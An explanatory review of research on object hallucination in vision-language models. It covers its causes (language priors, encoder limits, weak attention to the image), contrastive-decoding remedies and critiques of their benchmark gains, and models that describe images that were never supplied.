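Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, linked hallucinated objects to co-occurrence, uncertainty and position in the description. Co-occurrence is the tendency of objects to appear together, as grass and sky do. For two objects a and b, the researchers measured it as

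(descriptions that mention both) / (descriptions that mention a + descriptions that mention b)

If 100 descriptions mention a fork, 300 mention a plate and 80 mention both, the result is 80/400, or 0.2. A caption's score is the sum of these values over every pair of a hallucinated object and another object in the caption. Captions with hallucinations tended to score higher, but this is weak evidence because a caption with no hallucinated objects would score zero by definition. The adversarial questions in POPE are a better test. In that test, MiniGPT-4 accepted absent objects far more often when they were objects that often appear alongside something in the picture.

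Zhou and colleagues measured uncertainty as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the object's name. A probability of 90% scores 0.11, and 10% scores 2.3. Most hallucinated objects had high scores, so these models' probabilities often showed some sign of uncertainty that didn't appear in the text.

Hallucinated objects also tended to appear near the end of a description. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model's description follows the image closely at first, then drifts as errors and uncertainty accumulate, much as errors snowball in text. Two later experiments support the idea that earlier text matters. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the next-token probabilities of LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, with and without the image. The divergence between the two, which is zero if the image makes no difference, fell unevenly from 1.36 at the first token of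 a response to 0.42 at the thirteenth. Many of those tokens did not name objects, though, and the image may matter little for predicting a word like "the".

In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the earlier text directly by having a model continue either a plain opening or one with extra descriptive words but no extra objects. Hallucinated objects appeared in 20% of continuations after the plain opening and 32% after the descriptive one, although the continuations were the same length. The share of mentioned objects that were absent hardly changed (23.7% and 24.1%). The descriptive opening therefore probably led the model to name more objects, without making each one much more likely to be absent.

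Zhou and colleagues also proved, for a greatly simplified model with two objects, that training on data in which the objects appear together less often reduces errors. They then used all three patterns to build LURE, a separate model that revises finished descriptions. LURE substitutes a placeholder for each object that is doubtful or mentioned late in the description, then uses the image to fill in the placeholder or remove it. On six open models, it reduced hallucination more than earlier methods did. The patterns evidently help find errors, but they don't show whether the errors start in the encoder or the language model.

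### Differences the image encoder misses

Most open vision-language models of the time used an encoder called CLIP, which, like Flamingo's, was trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Captions rarely mention which way a dog is facing, so an encoder trained on them may not learn to record it. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) tested this by searching two large image collections for pairs of images that look clearly different but have nearly identical CLIP vectors.

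To find the pairs automatically, the researchers used a second encoder, DINOv2, which had learned from images alone. They kept pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. From these they chose 150 pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about the differences, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" A model earned credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both pictures, so guessing would score 25%.

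People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Only two models, GPT-4V and Gemini, scored above chance (25%) on pairs, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people. A model that can't distinguish the pictures would tend to give the same answer for both and get no credit, which could explain the scores below chance.

The researchers sorted the questions into nine kinds, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint. Newer and larger versions of CLIP made progress on only two of them, colour and the state of an object. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP, did worst on the kinds of question where CLIP also did badly, and their scores had correlations above 0.7 with CLIP's. Adding DINOv2's vectors to a LLaVA model improved its answers about visual details. Mixing them with CLIP's vectors made the model worse at following instructions, but alternating the two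 sets in the input avoided this.

This is good evidence that an encoder can lose visible information. It is weaker evidence of how often that loss causes object hallucination, because the researchers selected pictures that confuse CLIP, and most of the questions are about details of an object rather than whether it is there.

### Less attention to the image

Each attention head in the language model spreads its attention over all the tokens so far, including those that represent the image. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, measured the share of attention that goes to the image when the model names an object. They had the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 describe 2,000 photographs in detail, which gave them 4,397 names of real objects and 1,842 of hallucinated ones.

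The model seemed to use the image mainly in two stages. In layers 5 to 18, the position where the object's name would appear gathered information from the image. In layers 19 to 26, passing the vectors for parts of the image through the model's own output layer began to produce suitable words. Attention to the image in the first stage was lower for hallucinated objects than for real ones. In a random pair of one real and one hallucinated object, the real one had the higher attention about 74% of the time.

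When the model mentioned a bus that was in the picture, its attention heads mostly focused on the bus, but different heads focused on different objects when it mentioned people who weren't there. Jiang and colleagues think the model then combines features of several objects into one that isn't in the picture.

They tested this by changing the model's attention as it wrote, combining information from different heads in the middle layers. Across three models, this lowered the average share of descriptions with a hallucinated object by up to 24.1 percentage points, and the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated by up to 6.3 points, without removing much detail. Attention therefore seems to influence hallucination as well as correlate with it.

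Jiang and colleagues present this as an alternative to explanations based on language, which they say have overlooked the visual side, but the two are compatible. If the words "a plate of broccoli and a" already make "fork" very likely, the model may produce it without using much of the image. The language prior would then be the cause of the low attention to the image.

### Hiding the picture

A more direct way to expose a language prior is to make the picture harder to see and check which answers replace the right one. Sicong Leng (not the Leng who studied models' confidence ratings), Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* by adding random noise to images. One picture showed a black banana among other fruit. As the noise increased, the probability of "black" fell, and the model began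 to favour "yellow" and "green", the usual colours of bananas. In photographs from MSCOCO, noise also made models more likely to hallucinate objects that are common in the collection or often appear with a dining table.

These answers moved towards what is usual, whereas noise alone could have made them random. This shows that models rely on language priors and common object combinations when visual information is poor, but not that these cause hallucinations when the picture is clear.

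Ren and colleagues took POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and gave its CLIP encoder the simpler task of comparing the picture with the phrase "A photo of a [object]" to decide whether the object was there. The encoder was right 83% of the time. They concluded that it usually detects the object and that the language model is mainly at fault.

The other reported figures weaken this conclusion considerably. The encoder's recall was 98.3% and its precision was 83.7%. Together with its accuracy, these figures imply that about 82% of the questions concerned objects that were in the picture. LLaVA's errors were therefore mostly failures to detect objects, and a program that always answered "yes" would have done almost as well as the encoder. The same figures imply that where LLaVA had hallucinated an object, the encoder was right only about 15% of the time.

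Ren and colleagues also compared LLaVA's answer probabilities with those its language model gave without a picture. The divergence was 0.46 when LLaVA was wrong and 1.20 when it was right, so its wrong answers were closer to those it would have given without the picture. In one example, a picture shows Snow White with six dwarfs, but a larger LLaVA model answers seven with or without the picture. These results fit a strong language prior, but the divergence would also be small if the encoder passed on too little information to change the answer.

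### Subtracting the expected answer

If a language prior causes an error, removing its influence should correct it. Leng and colleagues based visual contrastive decoding, or VCD, on this idea. The software runs the model on the clear image and on a noisy copy, then adjusts the score of each possible next token:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × (score with clear image) − α × (score with noisy image)

The number α sets the strength of the correction, and softmax turns the adjusted scores into probabilities as usual. Suppose a photograph shows broccoli and a carrot but no fork, and the model has to complete "a plate of broccoli and a". With made-up scores and α = 1, the correction works like this:

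| Next word | Score, clear image | Score, noisy image | Adjusted score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot (present) | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 38% | 69% |
| Fork (absent) | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 62% | 31% |

Noise lowers the score for "carrot" a lot but barely lowers the score for "fork", because the "fork" score never depended much on the picture. Chen and colleagues point out that the correction favours the real object only when noise lowers its score more than the false object's.

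The opposite can happen if the encoder has mistaken the shiny edge of the plate for a fork. Noise would hide the edge, so the score for "fork" might fall from 3.0 to 1.0 while the score for "carrot" fell only from 2.5 to 1.5. The adjusted scores would be 5.0 and 3.5, raising the probability of "fork" from 62% to 82%. Contrastive decoding is therefore a useful causal test, because it should correct errors that come from expectation and may worsen those that come from misreading the image.

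VCD also has a plausibility constraint, which discards any token whose original probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. Without this constraint, the subtraction could promote an absurd word just because the noisy image made it even less likely. Leng and colleagues normally set the fraction to 0.1. They report that the complete method improved F1 on POPE by up to 7.4 points.

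Ren and colleagues' method, NoLan, removes the picture instead of adding noise. The simpler version keeps α at 1, while the other varies it between 0.8 and 1.6, using larger values when the answers with and without the picture are more alike. At the average divergences they measured, α would be about 1.6 for wrong answers and 1.4 for right ones, so the adjustment is fairly small. The variable version raised accuracy on POPE by up to 6.45 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 7.21 for another open model, Qwen-VL.

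### Where the higher scores come from

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that contrastive decoding improves POPE scores for reasons unrelated to hallucination. One reason is that the baseline model usually samples its answers at random. When asked whether a picture contained a phone, LLaVA-1.5 gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would produce the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The plausibility constraint removes "yes" because it is less than a tenth as probable as "no". The model then always answers this question correctly, without any contrast between images. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable answer, has the same effect.

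The other reason is that answers shift towards "yes". The model mostly answers "no" on noisy images, so subtracting its scores for those images makes "yes" more likely whatever the original image shows. This helps on questions where the model originally answered "no" too often. Yin and colleagues got comparable gains just by adding an instruction to answer "yes" if possible.

The table shows both effects for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's random questions about MSCOCO images. The first two rows use figures from Ren and colleagues, and the last two use figures from Yin and colleagues. Some of the "yes" rates are calculated from accuracy and other published scores.

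| Method | Accuracy | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 83.3% | 72.8% | 6.2% |
| NoLan, variable version, with sampling | 87.0% | 76.1% | 2.1% |
| Greedy decoding, no correction | 87.1% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| VCD with greedy decoding | 88.6% | 85.0% | 7.8% |

NoLan scores almost the same as greedy decoding with no correction. The figures come from separate papers that may have used different prompts, but the gap is also small on the adversarial questions from another image collection, GQA, where greedy decoding scores 80.9% and NoLan 81.2%. In these two settings, at least, the whole improvement seems to come from making the answers less random.

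VCD did change the greedy answers, and it raised accuracy by 1.5 points. But it also made object hallucination worse, because the model answered "yes" for nearly four times as many absent objects. On the adversarial GQA questions, where the model already answered "yes" too often, VCD lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the gains are "entirely unrelated" to reducing hallucination. Chen and colleagues agree that the usual scores are misleading but don't dismiss every method. In their comparison, AvisC, which alters the visual input according to the model's attention, raised the rate of "yes" answers for present objects from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered it for absent objects from 8.1% to 7.0%. VCD raised both rates. Making sampling less random can also improve both figures, as the table shows, so yes-or-no accuracy can't show whether a method reduces hallucination.

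Chen and colleagues therefore examine the model's scores instead of its final answer. They give a model five possible objects for each of 2,000 images and measure, before discarding any candidates, whether the correction raises the real objects' scores relative to the false ones. Some methods did this consistently, while others made larger corrections with more errors. This is why increasing α helped some methods and harmed others. Contrastive decoding can evidently counteract a language prior, but an improvement on POPE alone doesn't show that it has.

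### The two failures compared

| | Factual hallucination | Object hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| **Example** | Ilse Varnhout was born in Ghent | There is a fork beside the plate, when there isn't |
| **What the output is false to** | The world | The image supplied |
| **Was the evidence available when the model answered?** | Often not, if the model answers from its weights alone, although it may have stored a fact that it fails to recall | Usually yes, although the encoder may have lost it |
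| **What a perfect model would do** | Recall the fact, or abstain if it doesn't have it | Look at the image, and abstain only if the image is unclear |
| **Usual cause** | The fact is rare or missing in the training text, and training favours a guess | Expectations about language and scenes outweigh weak or poorly used visual information |
| **Usual test** | Questions without documents, with wrong answers and abstentions counted separately | Objects named in captions, yes-or-no questions, altered images |
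| **What helps** | Retrieval, training the model to abstain, penalties for wrong answers | Better encoders, better use of attention, checking the description against the image |

In both factual and object hallucination, the model relies on learned patterns where it should rely on evidence. After "She was born in", the likely continuation is a town, and after "a plate of broccoli and a", it is something found near plates.

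The two kinds of hallucination may also be similar inside the models. Ferrando and colleagues found that some attention heads in Gemma attended less to unknown names than to known ones, and Jiang and colleagues found that LLaVA attended less to the image when it hallucinated an object. In both cases, the position where the answer begins may receive less information from the input. But these were separate experiments on small open models, and nobody has shown that the mechanism is the same.

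The difference matters most for abstention. "I don't know" suits a question about Varnhout's birthplace, but for a clear photograph of a plate with no fork, the best answer is that there is no fork, which the model has to get from the picture. A model trained to say "I don't know" about forks would hallucinate less but still fail at its task. Kalai and colleagues' argument about facts that appear once in the training text doesn't apply here, because the model can detect whether there is a fork in a photograph it wasn't trained on.

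Object hallucination is therefore closer to an unfaithful summary than to an invented birthday, because the model's input contains the correct information. The same is true when a summariser writes "Nigel Goldsmith" although the source text says Zac Goldsmith.

### A real museum with an invented date

A factual hallucination can occur even when the prompt contains an image. Suppose someone shows a model a photograph of a village museum and asks when the museum opened. The model identifies the museum correctly but makes up the year 1887. Nothing in the photograph contradicts the date, and a test that only counts objects the model mentions that aren't in the photograph would not detect the error.

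The same wrong date could also come from a visual failure, if the model mistook the museum for another that did open in 1887 and gave that building's correct date. Asking the question again with the museum's name and no picture would help tell the two causes apart. If the model now gives the right year, the year was in its weights, but the model either didn't recognise the building or didn't connect the picture with that fact. If the year is carved above the door, the model could have read it from the picture without having stored it.

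### Animals with an extra leg

A model's answer can also contradict a picture because it matches what is usually true of the thing shown. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things. They added a leg to 91 animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, and made similar changes to logos, flags, chessboards and other patterns. They then asked models neutral counting questions about the altered features, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

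Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17.05% accuracy overall and 2.12% on animal legs, and they gave the usual answer 75.7% of the time. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%.

When a model looks at a picture of a five-legged puma and says it has four legs, its answer is true of pumas in general and matches the training data, but it is wrong about the image. Knowing more about pumas would not help and might make the answer worse. The larger Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL models tended to do worse than the smaller ones and to give the usual answer more often.

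This is also better evidence than NoLan's encoder test that the error comes from the language side. A simple classifier that read only the image encoder's output judged the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy. It can't have used the five commercial models, because their internal states are not public. At least for legs, the information had reached the encoder's output, but the complete models still gave the usual number. Writing the subject's name on the altered picture, such as "Adidas" above a four-striped logo, lowered the models' accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points.

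Expectation is only part of the problem, because the models often miscounted even with fewer cues to the expected number. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, which had helped identify the subject, the usual answer fell from 75.7% of responses to 35.1%. Accuracy rose only to 38.1%, while other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%. On the altered pictures with their backgrounds intact, two models trained to count averaged 36% accuracy, about twice the average of the five leading models.

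Asking the models to check their answers or rely only on the image helped very little. More reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on part of the test, but even longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. GPT-5 and Grok 4 made similar mistakes.

These results fit with *Eyes Wide Shut?* better than they first appear to. CLIP may fail to encode which way a dog faces, while another encoder may capture how many legs the dog has but the language model fails to use that information. Whether the error arises in the encoder or in the language model seems to depend on the encoder and the question.

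### Pictures that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", without attaching an image. All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details anyway, which the researchers call a mirage. The models did this in more than 60% of cases on average, and most did it 90% to 100% of the time when given extra instructions that researchers commonly use in evaluations.

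The descriptions sometimes included details as specific as car number plates and expiry dates. In another test, Gemini 3 Pro was asked 200 times to make a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, all of them missing. It named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. Some of these diseases, such as melanoma and one type of heart attack, would require urgent treatment. If an image failed to upload, a user could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis with no sign that the image was missing.

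Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations. They define a hallucination as an ungrounded detail within a valid situation. In a mirage, the situation is false, because the model responds as if it had received an image when it had not. Its answer may still be correct. Under the usual, broader definition, a mirage is also a hallucination.

Answering a question about a missing image looks like object hallucination, but the remedy is closer to that for factual hallucination. The evidence isn't available, so a perfect model would say that there is no image and ask for it. The question also falsely assumes that an image was provided, but the model can reject that premise without knowing anything about the world. It only needs to know whether its input contains an image.

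This raises the possibility that models partly ignore images they do receive. Without the images, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six common visual tests. This overstates how much they could work out from the text, since many questions were multiple-choice and random guesses would get some right. The questions themselves also give away answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

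To see what the images contributed, the researchers removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without one. About a quarter of each test remained. With images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.8% on the remaining questions from MMMU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, down from 81.0% on the whole test. On questions about microscope images, its score fell from 68.8% to 23.2%. The second result may understate the model's ability, because the procedure removes questions that models guessed correctly and keeps those whose wording points to a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining microscope questions, less than the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The MMMU-Pro score is still good evidence that a leading model can use images well on some subjects.

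### What the 2026 evaluations found

High mirage rates have appeared in more than one test. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found rates of 57.3% to 75.0% in 14 vision-language models, using 19,004 examples from ten subject areas. Asadi and colleagues found that the latest version of a model could have a higher rate than an older one. Developers had replaced the commercial models in that study by late 2026, so its figures may not describe their successors.

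These rates can't be compared with POPE scores, because the rates measure what a model does when useful visual evidence is missing, while POPE measures how often it reports an object that isn't in a picture it has received. Much of the evidence on contrastive decoding comes from LLaVA-1.5 and other 2023 models, so it is of limited use for current systems.

A separate program can catch many mirages before the user sees them. Miah and colleagues use a CLIP encoder to check how well the question matches the image, and withhold the answer if the image seems unrelated, blank or full of noise. This reduced the mirage rate to 7.5%, or to between 5.9% and 7.2% when combined with other signals. The check can catch an unrelated scan more easily than a missing fork, because a picture of a dinner table matches a question about forks whether or not it contains one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) addresses the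 harder case, in which the model receives an image but may not be using it. It compares the answers with and without the image, and tests whether the model's internal activity reveals the difference.

The alternative is to train the model itself. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes mirages to training that never shows models how to respond when the image is missing or wrong. This recalls Kang and colleagues' finding that models learn to abstain when refusals are paired with the right questions in training. The proposed method first contrasts the correct image for a question with incorrect ones, then teaches the model to decline. Across ten base models, mirage rates on unsuitable images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages about blank images disappeared, and the remaining errors involved wrong images from the same field, such as one patient's scan in place of another's.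 The trained models also declined some questions about suitable images.
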